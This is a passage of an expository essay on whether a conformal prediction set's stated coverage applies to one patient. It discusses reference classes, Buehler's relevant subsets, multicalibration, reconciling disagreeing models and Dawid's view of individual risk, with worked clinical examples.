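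A doctor can give up the general figure for a group without having an exact one to replace it. In another of Thorn's examples, 51 percent of the balls in a company's urns are red, and a particular ball comes from an urn of 100. The probability that it is red is 0.51. Then someone discovers that 49 of the balls in that urn are white, so at most 51 are red. Several earlier theories would keep the probability at 0.51, since the new information only sets an upper limit consistent with it. Thorn objects that this urn can now only match the average or fall below it. His test is whether we know more about the smaller class than we would about an arbitrary subset of the same size. By this test, a doctor who knows that the system does no better on pregnant patients than on others, and may do worse, should stop using 90 percent for them even if nobody has measured their coverage. In *Direct Inference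 from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn similarly proposes that minimal frequency information about a narrower class is enough to defeat an inference from a broader one, as long as nobody has rigged the narrower class.

### Relevant subsets and Buehler's bets

Ronald Fisher applied a similar condition to probability itself, which he considered meaningful only if no recognisable subset of cases had a different probability. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, note that he treated this as an axiom and did not work out when it holds. In 1959, the statistician Robert Buehler turned the condition into a test by imagining a betting game, which Cousins describes with two players named Peter and Paula.

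Peter announces a series of intervals from a method with 95 percent coverage. If he thinks each one has a 95 percent probability of being right, he should be willing to offer odds of 19 to 1 on it. Paula sees the same data and knows no more about the truth. She can bet for an interval, bet against it or decline. Suppose she finds a betting rule that makes money in the long run, whatever the truth is. If the coverage of the intervals she picks always differs from 95 percent in the same direction, and by at least some fixed amount, they form a relevant subset. If the direction is always the same but the difference can become arbitrarily small, Buehler called the subset semi-relevant.

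The phrase "whatever the truth is" rules out most subsets. Coverage in a subset is typically above the stated level for some true values and below it for others, and Paula can't exploit this because she doesn't know the true value. She also can't exploit the class that contains only the interval in front of her, because she can't tell whether that interval is right. Buehler's test therefore needs no special rule for one-member classes.

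Cousins applies the test to the physicist whose upper limit is her reading plus 1.64. Paula always wins when that limit is negative. She also gains on average if she bets against every limit from a reading below 0.7. At most 93.4 percent of those limits are true, so the correct odds are at most about 14 to 1, and Peter is offering 19 to 1.

Semi-relevant subsets are common, even for methods that statisticians otherwise considered reasonable. Cousins reports that several statisticians settled on a weaker requirement, that a method should have no relevant subset in which coverage falls below the stated level.

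### Two draws and an interval

Pawitan and colleagues give an example in which the stated level is far from the right figure for any single case. Let θ be an unknown whole number. Someone draws two numbers independently, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, and reports the interval from the smaller to the larger. The interval misses θ in only two of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, when both are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1, so its coverage is 7/9, or about 78 percent.

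| The two draws | Possible pairs | Pairs whose interval contains θ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Agree | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All pairs | 9 | 7 | 7/9 |

Anyone can see whether the draws agree. If they are 3 and 5, then θ must be 4. If they are 3 and 4, then θ is one of those two numbers, and the interval contains both. If they are 3 and 3, then θ could be 2, 3 or 4, and the interval contains only 3. The right figure is 7/9 before the draws, but afterwards it is 1 if they differ and 1/3 if they agree.

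Suppose someone sees 3 and 3 but still gives the interval a probability of 7/9. The classical way to check whether this costs him money is to look for a Dutch Book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to argue that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability. This man's credences do obey them, as long as he gives a probability of 2/9 to the interval being wrong, so an opponent who bets with him alone cannot guarantee a profit from this pair of draws.

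In Buehler's game he loses in the long run, though he might win any particular bet. He would pay 7/9 of a dollar, about 78 cents, for a ticket that pays one dollar if the interval contains θ. When the draws agree, such tickets pay out only a third of the time, so he loses about 44 cents per ticket on average.

Pawitan and colleagues add a betting market where the ticket sells for 33 cents and all traders can see the draws and know how they arise. With just one pair of draws, an opponent can sell the man a ticket for 78 cents, buy an identical one from the market for 33, and keep the difference of about 44 cents whether or not the interval contains θ. Pawitan and colleagues call a confidence level epistemic if someone can use it as a betting price without exposing himself to this kind of sure loss.

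The market version avoids the complaint that a long-run loss is irrelevant to someone who faces a single case, because the loss occurs in that case. But much of the argument depends on the market price. Traders settle on 33 cents because they take the frequency among matching draws as the value of this particular ticket, which is itself a direct inference. The argument shows that someone who refuses to make the inference will lose money to people who make it, but it doesn't independently show that those people are right. There is also no such market for a patient's diagnosis.

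Pawitan and colleagues also prove, roughly, that no relevant subsets remain when one calculates the confidence level from the likelihood of the complete data, which is the probability of everything observed, under the model, for each possible value of θ. In the example, this calculation gives 1 when the draws differ and 1/3 when they agree, and no further feature of the draws would give Paula an advantage. A statistician can then claim to have left out no relevant fact in the data, as the second view requires.

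A hospital that uses conformal prediction cannot say the same, because the theorem doesn't by itself apply to conformal sets. The theorem is about confidence intervals for a parameter, such as θ, in a model whose form is known. A conformal set predicts the outcome of a new case, and people use the method largely because they don't need to know the model.

### Set size as a relevant subset

Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, also interpret a 95 percent conformal set in terms of bets. Before seeing the data, a person can safely offer 19-to-1 odds that the set will contain the truth, but may want to withdraw the offer after calculating the set. Shafer and Vovk conclude, like Neyman, that the 95 percent probability belongs to the method and not to the particular set. They still think it useful to know that 95 percent of one's predictions are correct.

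The reason for withdrawing the offer is clearest when there are only two possible answers. A set that contains both is certain to be right, and an empty set is certain to be wrong. This is true in every population, so each kind of set passes Buehler's test for a relevant subset. Because sets with both answers are never wrong, all the misses occur among the others. If a method has 90 percent coverage and 80 percent of its sets contain both answers, half of the remaining sets are wrong.

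Shafer and Vovk tested this on measurements of 100 irises from two species. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers and each time predicted the species of one flower from its sepal length, using the other 24 as known examples. The coverage level was 92 percent. They tried three scores: one compared the flower with its nearest neighbors, one with the average of each species, and one with a boundary between the species found by a support-vector machine, a standard classification method.

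| Score | Coverage of all 1,000 sets | Sets with one species | Coverage of these | Sets with both species | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 96% | 196 | 84% | 795 | 9 |
| Species average | 92% | 474 | 93% | 477 | 49 |
| Support-vector machine | 96% | 237 | 82% | 762 | 1 |

For two of the scores, the sets contained the true species more often than promised overall, but sets with a single species were right only 84 and 82 percent of the time. A botanist who quoted 92 percent for one of these answers would be overconfident, and one who quoted the observed 96 percent would be even more overconfident. With the species average, single-species answers had about the promised coverage, because 49 of the 82 misses were empty sets, which anyone can recognise as wrong. The coverage of single-species answers therefore depends on the score and the population, and a user has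 to learn it from records.

Coverage can also vary with the length of the list. Suppose the clinic checks 1,000 prediction sets. Of the 600 that list one diagnosis, 522 are right, or 87 percent. Of the 400 that list several, 378 are right, or 94.5 percent. The total is 900, which matches the 90 percent guarantee. A patient whose list has one diagnosis should use 87 percent if she knows nothing else relevant. She might have expected a single diagnosis to be right more often, because it looks more certain than a list of four. A clinic that reports only the 90 percent leaves out the effect of the list's length, which every patient can see, whereas even a doctor might miss a rare presentation.

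Shafer and Vovk suggest reporting a second number, the credibility of the prediction, to warn of unusual cases. It is the miss rate at which the prediction set first becomes empty as the coverage level is lowered. One of their flowers had longer sepals than any other in its sample. With the nearest-neighbor score, its 92 percent prediction set contained only the correct species, but the set was empty at two-thirds coverage because the flower was unusual for either species. Its credibility was 32 percent with that score and only 8 percent with the score based on the species average. A low credibility shows that a case is unlike the earlier ones, but it doesn't provide a new coverage figure for cases of that kind.

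### Empty sets at random

A method can also create relevant subsets by chance alone. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure that gives each person an empty set with probability 1 − p. Everyone else gets an ordinary conformal set, but at the higher coverage level of

(1 − α) / p.

Suppose a hospital promises 90 percent coverage and gives an empty list to a random 5 percent of patients. It then needs a level of 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent, for the rest. Of 1,000 patients, 50 get an empty list and 950 get an ordinary one. About 900 of the ordinary lists are right, so the guarantee holds. But once the hospital has handed out the lists, 90 percent is the wrong figure for every patient. The 50 with empty lists know that their lists are wrong, and the others, if they know how the procedure works, should be 94.7 percent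 confident.

Checking coverage by age or presentation would not reveal the problem, because every kind of patient gets empty lists at the same rate, as with the roll of the ten-sided die. Min and colleagues prove that if the original method has a pointwise coverage guarantee, the altered one has it too. So even a guarantee for people with exactly the patient's recorded features would not be enough for the second view. She also has to consider what she can see in the prediction set itself.

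Min and colleagues present the procedure as a warning about how researchers compare methods. Researchers usually prefer the method with the smaller sets, as long as both methods reach the coverage level. In their example, 60 percent of patients recover within four years and 80 percent within five. Alice tells every patient to expect recovery within four years. Bob tells a random three-quarters of his patients to expect recovery within five years, and tells the others that they will recover immediately. Both are right for 60 percent of patients, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But Bob's intervals average 3.75 years long and Alice's are 4, so researchers would prefer Bob's method.

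The effect also appeared in a simulation with a coverage level of 90 percent. Giving 4 percent of cases a useless set reduced the average length from 22.9 to 22.6, while coverage stayed near 91 percent. Min and colleagues propose that researchers also measure how much one person's prediction set changes when they rerun a method on the same data.

For numerical outcomes, the procedure replaces the empty set with a single point, the model's best guess. This is worse for the patient in one respect, because she could easily mistake a single number for a very precise prediction, whereas an empty list is obviously useless. Only someone who knows how the hospital produced the predictions can recognise the bad ones.

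### Alfred at the rodeo

The hardest case for the second view is a person who belongs to two relevant groups, neither of which contains the other. Buehler had noticed this problem in his own theory. Cousins explains that two overlapping subsets can have biases in opposite directions, which complicates any attempt to correct a stated level for the bias in a relevant subset. The 34-year-old woman belongs to two such groups, since the figure for her presentation is below the clinic's average and the figure for her age is above it.

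Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* discusses an event where most of the audience did not pay. In a passage quoted in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the event is a rodeo, and a spectator named Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. Of all the spectators, 99 percent failed to pay, compared with 10 percent of the former boy scouts and 33 percent of the Canadians. What credence should we have that Alfred failed to pay? The two narrower classes take precedence over the 99 percent figure, but neither is narrower than the other, and Alfred is the only person who belongs to both.

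*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* also gives counts for the example, which happen to show that Alfred paid. Only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid, including 9 of the 10 boy scouts and 2 of the 3 Canadians. Since 9 and 2 make 11, at least one person who paid must have been both a boy scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 people had paid, the percentages would be almost the same, but Alfred might or might not have paid. The example is therefore a puzzle only with that small change, or for someone who knows only the percentages.

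Reichenbach would suspend judgment about Alfred. Thorn agrees that this avoids unjustified beliefs, but he thinks it is sometimes stricter than necessary. When we know the frequencies in two overlapping classes and nothing else relevant, he finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between them. For Alfred, that would be between 10 and 33 percent.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, goes further and defends a single number. His example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Of the residents with south-facing apartments, 60 percent own a car, and of those on the third floor, 40 percent do. Thorn forms every pair that consists of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. If there are ten residents in each group, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs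 of owners and 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of non-owners. Robert paired with himself belongs to this class, so Thorn infers that he owns a car with probability one half. For two frequencies r₁ and r₂, the general formula is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

Thorn justifies this with the rule of the narrowest class. Each pair must meet the conditions for both groups, so the class of pairs is more specific than either group and takes priority until someone has figures for the people who belong to both.

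In Alfred's case, one boy scout and one Canadian failed to pay, which makes one pair of non-payers. Nine boy scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 9 × 2 = 18 pairs of payers. The formula therefore gives a probability of 1/19, or about 5 percent, that Alfred failed to pay, which is lower than the rate of non-payment in either group. Thorn counts this kind of result in the formula's favor, since two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion should be stronger together.

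The formula is much less convincing in the clinic. With coverage of 70 percent for the woman's presentation and 96 percent for her age, it gives about 98 percent. Her rare presentation makes her list look more reliable, even though the system does worst on rare presentations. The formula gives this result because it treats any frequency above one half as evidence that she is covered, but 70 percent is a warning in a clinic with 90 percent coverage overall. Thorn's rule ignores the overall figure because the narrower classes defeat it, but without that figure one can't tell whether a group's coverage is better or worse than usual.

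The earlier assumption, that youth multiplies the odds of being covered by a constant factor, put her at about 83 percent. In the biopsy example, where the threshold is a risk of 8 percent, Thorn's formula implies a risk of about 2 percent and no biopsy, while the constant factor implies about 17 percent and a biopsy. The clinic's totals are consistent with both methods.

Bolinger distinguishes how probable something is from whether one may treat it as settled. She argues that even a very high probability may not justify assuming that Alfred failed to pay, because a mistake would wrong him. But she does not think direct inference must always fail in this way, and it is more likely to be acceptable when the risk of a mistake falls mostly on the person making the inference. A patient relying on a coverage figure for her own treatment is closer to that situation than a lender relying on one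 to reject an applicant.

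## The view that groups should be refined until no error can be detected

A doctor can never be sure that she has considered every relevant fact about a patient, so several computer scientists have proposed a condition that a hospital can check. The hospital can't observe one patient's probability of being covered, but it can count how often the system covers a group. They propose that the hospital compare its predictions with its records for every group it can identify with its data and computers, and correct the predictions wherever they are wrong. When no such test detects an error, nobody has evidence against the probability the system gives a patient, although it may still differ from her true probability.

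Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, explain why the view can't promise correct individual probabilities. Suppose that every day has a 50 percent chance of rain, or that God chose half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. The weather records would look the same either way. Similarly, a clinic's records can't show whether each patient with a rare presentation had a 30 percent risk of a miss, or whether a miss was certain for 30 percent of them and impossible for the rest.

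### Multicalibration

Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the central idea, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A predictor is any rule that gives each person a probability of some event. It is consistent with a group if its average prediction for the members is within a small tolerance, ε, of the share who experience the event. It is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, and some may depend on the predictions, such as all patients under 40 with a predicted risk of 30 percent.

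The procedure can start from any predictor. Suppose the clinic gives each of its 1,000 patients a 10 percent risk that her prediction set misses. It then compares the predicted risk with the recorded miss rate in each of four groups, two based on presentation and two on age, and accepts gaps of up to one percentage point. If a gap is larger, the clinic shifts the predicted risk of everyone in that group by the size of the gap.

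| Group corrected | Average predicted risk | Actual miss rate | Share of patients | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.0900 |
| Rare presentation | 10% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.0820 |
| Other presentation | 10% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.0800 |
| Under 40 | 6% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.0798 |
| 40 or over | 14% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.0796 |
| Rare presentation again | 31.6% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.0795 |

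The last column gives the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where a miss counts as 1 and a covered patient as 0. At the start, each of the 900 covered patients contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the 100 missed patients contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09.

Every correction lowers the average squared error over the population. Within a group, the average squared error is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the individual gaps. Shifting all the group's predictions by the average gap removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The population's average squared error therefore falls by the group's share of the population times the square of its average gap, which for the first correction is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008.

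Correcting one group can create an error in another. The age corrections raised the average prediction for rare presentations to 31.6 percent, so the clinic had to correct that group twice. But the process must end, because each correction lowers the clinic's squared error by at least 0.2 × 0.01² = 0.00002, and squared error can't fall below zero. The clinic could make at most 4,500 corrections, and it needed five.

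The improvement is an average over the group, and some members end up with worse predictions. If a patient has a rare presentation and her prediction set was right, raising her estimated risk of error from 10 to about 30 percent moves it further from the truth.

The 34-year-old woman's predicted risk is now 26.4 percent, after corrections of +20, −2 and −1.6 points. She gets this figure because each correction shifted the risk of everyone in a group by the same number of points. The earlier assumption that youth multiplies the odds by a constant factor gives her a risk of about 17 percent, and it also matches the records for all four groups. As Roth and colleagues note, multicalibrated predictors are not unique, and matching the records for these four groups does not determine the rate among the 20 young patients with rare presentations.

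### From homogeneous classes to outcome indistinguishability

In 1977, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the stricter condition that a reference class be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the probability of the event. The group of patients with rare presentations would not be homogeneous if the system covered, say, 60 percent of those with a family history of autoimmune disease and 75 percent of the others.

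In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert object that nobody can find, or even verify, a homogeneous class with finite data and computation, because Salmon's condition applies to every possible division of the class. Multicalibration relaxes the condition by considering only groups that someone can identify with limited computing power and measure with limited data.

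*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns a similar idea into a test. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either the real ones or ones a computer has drawn at random from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted 70 percent chance of survival appears as a survivor with probability 0.7. The program passes if every test the board can run gives a positive result about equally often on real and simulated outcomes.

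How hard this standard is to meet depends on what the board can see. It might see only the patients' files and outcomes, or also the predictions for those patients. With more access, it could run the program on patients of its choosing or read the code. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing when the board sees the predictions is essentially equivalent to multicalibration for a related collection of groups. When the board can run the program or read its code, passing may require a predictor far more complex than the board's tests. Dwork and colleagues take this as scientific support for letting auditors of risk-prediction tools run the program instead of only inspecting its past predictions.

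A program can pass the tests and still give every person the wrong probability. Suppose a system is certain to cover half the patients in a group and certain to miss the other half, but no feasible computation can tell the halves apart. A prediction of 50 percent for each patient would pass. Dwork and colleagues would also consider it the best prediction that anyone with limited computing power could make.

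### Two models that disagree

Two predictors can match the records for every group checked so far and still predict very different risks for many people. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. In their example, a hospital predicts which patients will need readmission and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. If two equally well-supported models give different patients the highest risks, the hospital seems to have no good reason to use one over the other.

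Roth and Tolbert argue that a hospital with enough data never has to remain in this position, because the disagreement reveals an error. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up no more than a share ε of the population.
2. Split these patients according to which model gives the higher risk. At least one of the two groups contains at least a share ε/2 of the population.
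3. Count the outcomes in that group. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε, so the actual rate can't be within ε/2 of both, and at least one model is wrong about the group.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by the size of its error, and return to step 1.

Suppose model A predicts a much higher risk of readmission than model B for 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. For these 200, the average predicted risk is 20 percent under A and 8 percent under B. The hospital finds that 36 of them, or 18 percent, needed readmission. Model B's predictions were 10 points too low on average, so the hospital raises them by 10 points for these patients, which reduces the model's mean squared error across all 1,000 patients by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. If the rate had been 14 percent, both models would have been wrong by six points on average.

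Nobody has to guess in advance which groups matter, since they are found where the models disagree. Supporters of either model should accept the corrections, because each one makes a model more accurate. As with multicalibration, the process has to end because squared error can't fall below zero.

To give a sense of the cost, Roth and Tolbert consider models with an initial squared error of at most 0.1. They want the final predictions to agree within 5 percentage points for 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence. The number of rounds then scales as

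0.1 / 0.05³ = 800,

and the number of labelled cases as

√0.1 × ln(20) / 0.05^3.5,

which is just under 34,000. These figures leave out constant factors. The limit that Roth and colleagues proved earlier includes them, and it allows up to 25,600 rounds in the same situation.

Real models seem to need far fewer rounds than the proved limit. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as reoffending, credit risk and income. It always finished within seven rounds, while the proved limit averaged about 2,800. In nearly all cases, no disagreements remained in the test data. But a disagreement counted only if the predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points, so two models could give the same defendant risks of 30 and 48 percent and still count as agreeing.

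Behzad and colleagues also found that when there are more than two models, their order affects the result. On one income dataset, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. The prediction for a person can therefore depend on which models people happened to propose, and when.

### Applying the argument to coverage

Roth and Tolbert apply their argument to events such as readmission, not to prediction sets. But it extends to coverage if the event is that a patient's set misses the true outcome. Once the hospital fixes its method for producing sets, each patient's set either misses or doesn't, and people can propose models of the risk of a miss.

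Treating 90 percent coverage as each patient's own probability amounts to proposing a model that gives everyone a 10 percent risk of a miss. Suppose a doctor instead proposes 30 percent for patients with rare presentations and 5 percent for the others. The two models differ by 20 points for patients with rare presentations, who make up a fifth of the clinic's patients, and the records contain 60 misses among these 200. The constant model is wrong about this group, so its supporter has to stop using 10 percent for them. This conclusion doesn't depend on what an individual probability is.

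The tolerance needs to be smaller for coverage than for readmission, because misses are usually rare. With a tolerance of 5 points, risks of 6 and 10 percent count as agreement, but they would lead to opposite decisions in the biopsy example, where a biopsy was worthwhile only above 8 percent. If the hospital wants agreement within one point for 99 percent of patients, the same formulas give 100,000 rounds and about 9.5 million labelled cases.

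The procedure also depends on someone proposing a better model. If two models both give everyone a 10 percent risk, they agree completely and the procedure would stop immediately, even though patients with rare presentations have a 30 percent risk. Roth and colleagues partly address this with contestable models. Anyone can challenge such a model by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong, and the model's owner has to correct the error if both the group and the error are large enough. One set of held-out data can support a very large number of challenges, but a patient's challenge would be rejected if her group were too small.

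### Group coverage from one calibration set

The hospital could make the sets larger for patients with rare presentations, instead of only warning them that their sets often miss. Calibrating each group separately works well when the groups don't overlap. When they do, the hospital can set each patient's threshold to a base value plus an adjustment for every listed group she belongs to. The 34-year-old woman would get one adjustment for her age and another for her presentation.

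Duchi (2025) analyzes this method in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, building on work by Jung and colleagues and by Gibbs and colleagues. The hospital chooses the adjustments that minimize a penalty over its calibration set. For 90 percent coverage, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit a threshold falls below a patient's score and 0.1 for each unit it rises above the score.

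Suppose 30 of the 100 calibration patients in a group have scores above their thresholds. Raising the group's adjustment slightly lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each of these 30 and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each of the other 70, a net reduction of 27 − 7 = 20. This reaches zero when about 10 of the 100 are above their thresholds, since 10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1. The same balance holds for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. Coverage is therefore close to the stated level in each group, which is the counterpart of multicalibration for prediction sets.

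How close it gets depends on the data. Let n be the number of calibration cases, d the number of groups, and p the share of the population in a particular group. Duchi proves that, for most calibration sets, the miss rate in every listed group exceeds α by at most an amount that scales roughly as

√(α × d × log n / (n × p)),

when the group has plenty of calibration cases. The quantity n × p is the number of such cases one would expect in the group. If a group is a quarter of the size, the possible excess doubles, and it also doubles if the hospital lists four times as many groups. Duchi cites a lower bound by Areces and colleagues which shows that methods of this kind can't do much better in general. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, the result applies to the particular calibration set that a hospital has, except in the small share of cases where the hospital was unlucky with its data.

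In a simulation with 20 features and a 90 percent target, coverage fell short when the calibration set was small, especially below about 20 cases per feature. Duchi also tested the method on photographs of 100 kinds of object, measuring coverage in ten different slices of the data. Adjusted thresholds kept coverage close to 90 percent, while a single threshold let it vary substantially more from slice to slice. A method by Gibbs and colleagues can achieve exact coverage in each listed group on average over calibration sets, but it solves a new optimization problem for every case and was about 8,000 times slower in the photograph test.

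### The cost of smaller groups

A hospital might hope to keep adding features until each group contains only patients who are alike in every recorded respect. It would soon run out of patients. Suppose it wants to check a group's coverage to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If coverage is near 90 percent, the standard formula gives

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

patients with known diagnoses. Twenty yes-or-no features divide the population into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. Finding 138 patients for each would take about 145 million patients, even if they were spread evenly over the cells. At 95 percent confidence, chance alone would also put the estimate off by more than 5 points in about one cell in 20, or some 52,000 cells.

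Multicalibration needs far fewer cases when it checks larger, overlapping groups. With the same 20 features, there are 40 groups defined by one answer and 760 defined by two. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that, for a finite collection of groups, the number of cases required grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of groups, divided by the cube of the permitted error. Going from these 800 groups to a million would only about double the number of cases required, while halving the permitted error would multiply it by eight.

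The number of groups is therefore a smaller obstacle than their size. Roth and Tolbert note that consistency in every group also requires more data as the rarest group gets rarer. If one patient in a million belongs to a cell, a hospital has to see about 138 million patients to expect 138 from that cell.

The amount of data needed to reconcile two models doesn't depend on how many features the hospital records. According to Roth and colleagues, this would be true even if each record included the position of every molecule in the patient's body. This is because the procedure measures outcomes only in the groups where the models disagree and can stop when those groups are small, so it never has to find the miss rate among people with one particular record.

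Oliver Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep neural networks can ease the reference class problem in certain cases, because they can learn from a very large number of features without overfitting (mistaking accidents in the training data for real patterns). A network might make good use of all 20 features without seeing 138 patients in every cell. Roth and Tolbert reject this argument. They regard training a model as an automatic way of forming groups, and point out that equally accurate networks often give the same people different predictions.

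Roth and Tolbert's reply shows that accuracy alone doesn't single out one correct number for a patient. It is less effective against the weaker claim that networks predict well on average for people with unusual combinations of features. By their own argument, if two networks disagree about many people, someone can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them. The disagreement is therefore evidence against those two networks, but a better one might still exist.

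### What the method offers one patient

The procedure guarantees that two models will agree about most people, but any one patient may be among the rest, and Roth and Tolbert do not claim to solve the problem for her. With a 5 percent tolerance, the models could still disagree about 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, possibly including all 20 young patients with a rare presentation.

Roth and colleagues consider this objection using the example of a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. But because there are few people like him, an institution can practically treat them differently, for example by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favorable to them. A hospital could likewise ask a second doctor to review every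 patient whose risk of a miss is in dispute. This would help the patient, but it wouldn't tell her how likely her set is to be right.

The proofs also give small groups little protection. Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate for a group, reconciling it with a less accurate model limits how badly the second can do for that group. But the result holds only if the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, where α here is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree. With both tolerances at 0.05, this is 59 percent, so the proof doesn't apply to any minority. The procedure may still help smaller groups in practice.

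A patient gains more when the models agree about her, because she knows that the choice between them can't greatly affect her predicted risk. But both models could be wrong about her, and a later challenge could change that prediction.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method and not a property of the event itself, and that a person shouldn't expect a probability to be more than that. The reference class problem is then "not actually a problem", because people can choose a method that they expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to treat this as her own risk, as long as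 she understood that it depended on the method.

Höltgen explains why probabilities are useful in terms of totals, which matter most to an insurer or a hospital with many cases. A person choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes only a few such decisions, and Höltgen thinks it is too much to assume that the predictions will be calibrated on so few. A method's good record gives her some reason to trust its next prediction, but she can't rely on other cases to balance an error in her own.

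## The view that a statement about one person needs a model of that person

The clinic's totals are consistent with any coverage from 0 to 100 percent among the 20 young patients with a rare presentation. On the fourth view, giving the 34-year-old woman a probability requires an assumption that goes beyond such counts. The assumption might be a causal account of why the system misses, a prior (the probabilities someone holds before seeing the data), or a parametric model (a formula with a few unknown constants that analysts estimate from everybody's records). Anyone who gives her a probability should state the assumption so that others can challenge it.

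Here are four assumptions that fit the clinic's totals:

| Assumption | Coverage among the 20 | Risk of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Youth multiplies the odds of being covered by the same factor for both presentations | 83% | 17% |
| Misses have two independent causes, one tied to presentation and one to age | 73% | 27% |
| A rare presentation causes extra misses only after the age of 40 | 96% | 4% |
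| Every count from 0 to 20 is equally plausible | 50% | 50% |

Logistic regression, a standard parametric model in medicine, assumes the constant factor if analysts enter age and presentation as separate terms. With two independent causes, the system covers a patient only if neither occurs, so her probability of being covered is the product of two factors. Given the totals, that product must be about 73 percent for the 20 patients. The last row is a prior.

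In the biopsy example, a biopsy was worthwhile above a risk of 8 percent, so it is worthwhile under every assumption except the third. The doctor can't determine from the totals which assumption is right, but she might be able to from medical knowledge. If chronic illnesses in older patients hide the signs that the system needs to recognise a rare presentation, she has a reason to prefer the third.

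### Dawid on groups and individuals

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) distinguishes two directions of reasoning: from the frequency in a group to what it implies for a member, and from a probability for each individual to the frequencies those probabilities should produce.

Reasoning from group to individual works well for coin tosses. Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone regards a series of tosses as exchangeable, she must also believe that the share of heads will settle at some value. If she learned that value and nothing else, she should use it as the probability of heads on each toss. Exchangeability here is a judgment made with limited information, so a teacher can treat her students' results as exchangeable even if she knows some are much abler than others, as long as she can't tell which. Once she learns that Karl is especially bright, the class's failure rate is no longer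 her probability that he will fail.

Suppose Karl fails 10 percent of his other examinations, and 60 percent of the other students fail statistics. Someone who knew only one of these figures could reasonably use it as Karl's risk of failing statistics, but someone who knows both has to combine them. Dawid notes that the general method for doing so requires advanced mathematics. The same difficulty arises for the woman of 34, with her age and presentation in place of the student and the examination.

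Dawid sees little reason to believe in "deep" risk, a stable value at which a person's risk would settle as the description of that person became more complete. The group of people who match the description shrinks to one before anyone could observe the risk settling. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the molecules in the thumb, the coin and the air might turn the probability of heads into 0 or 1.

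Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening, by whatever method she likes. Over many days, the share of rainy days should be close to her average forecast. This is a weak test, because if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent will pass. So Dawid also requires the two to match on every subset of days that someone could pick out in advance using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The forecaster who always says 50 percent fails when tested on alternate days, because those days are either all wet or all dry.

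This stricter test resembles multicalibration, but it covers an endless sequence of cases. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must eventually become almost identical. This agreement doesn't determine a correct probability for any particular day or patient, because it holds only in the limit, and a forecaster could change her forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass. No method can guarantee passing for every possible sequence of weather, and forecasters with more detailed information would converge on different values.

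Dawid concludes that individual risk remains a deeply problematic concept but that people can still use it carefully. His example is Cain, a prisoner who is eligible for parole. Dawid would consider everything he knows about Cain and about other people, then give the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. Others have reason to trust this number if his earlier forecasts agreed with what happened. They shouldn't judge it by how close it is to Cain's objective risk, because Dawid writes of objective risks that "there are no such things!" He also accepts a trade-off, in which considering more details about Cain leaves fewer similar cases for testing the forecaster.

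### Whether pointwise coverage exists

In a side note to *On conformal prediction*, Cherian doubted that pointwise coverage is the right goal in many machine learning problems. He asked, for example, what is random about an image's label once its pixels are given.

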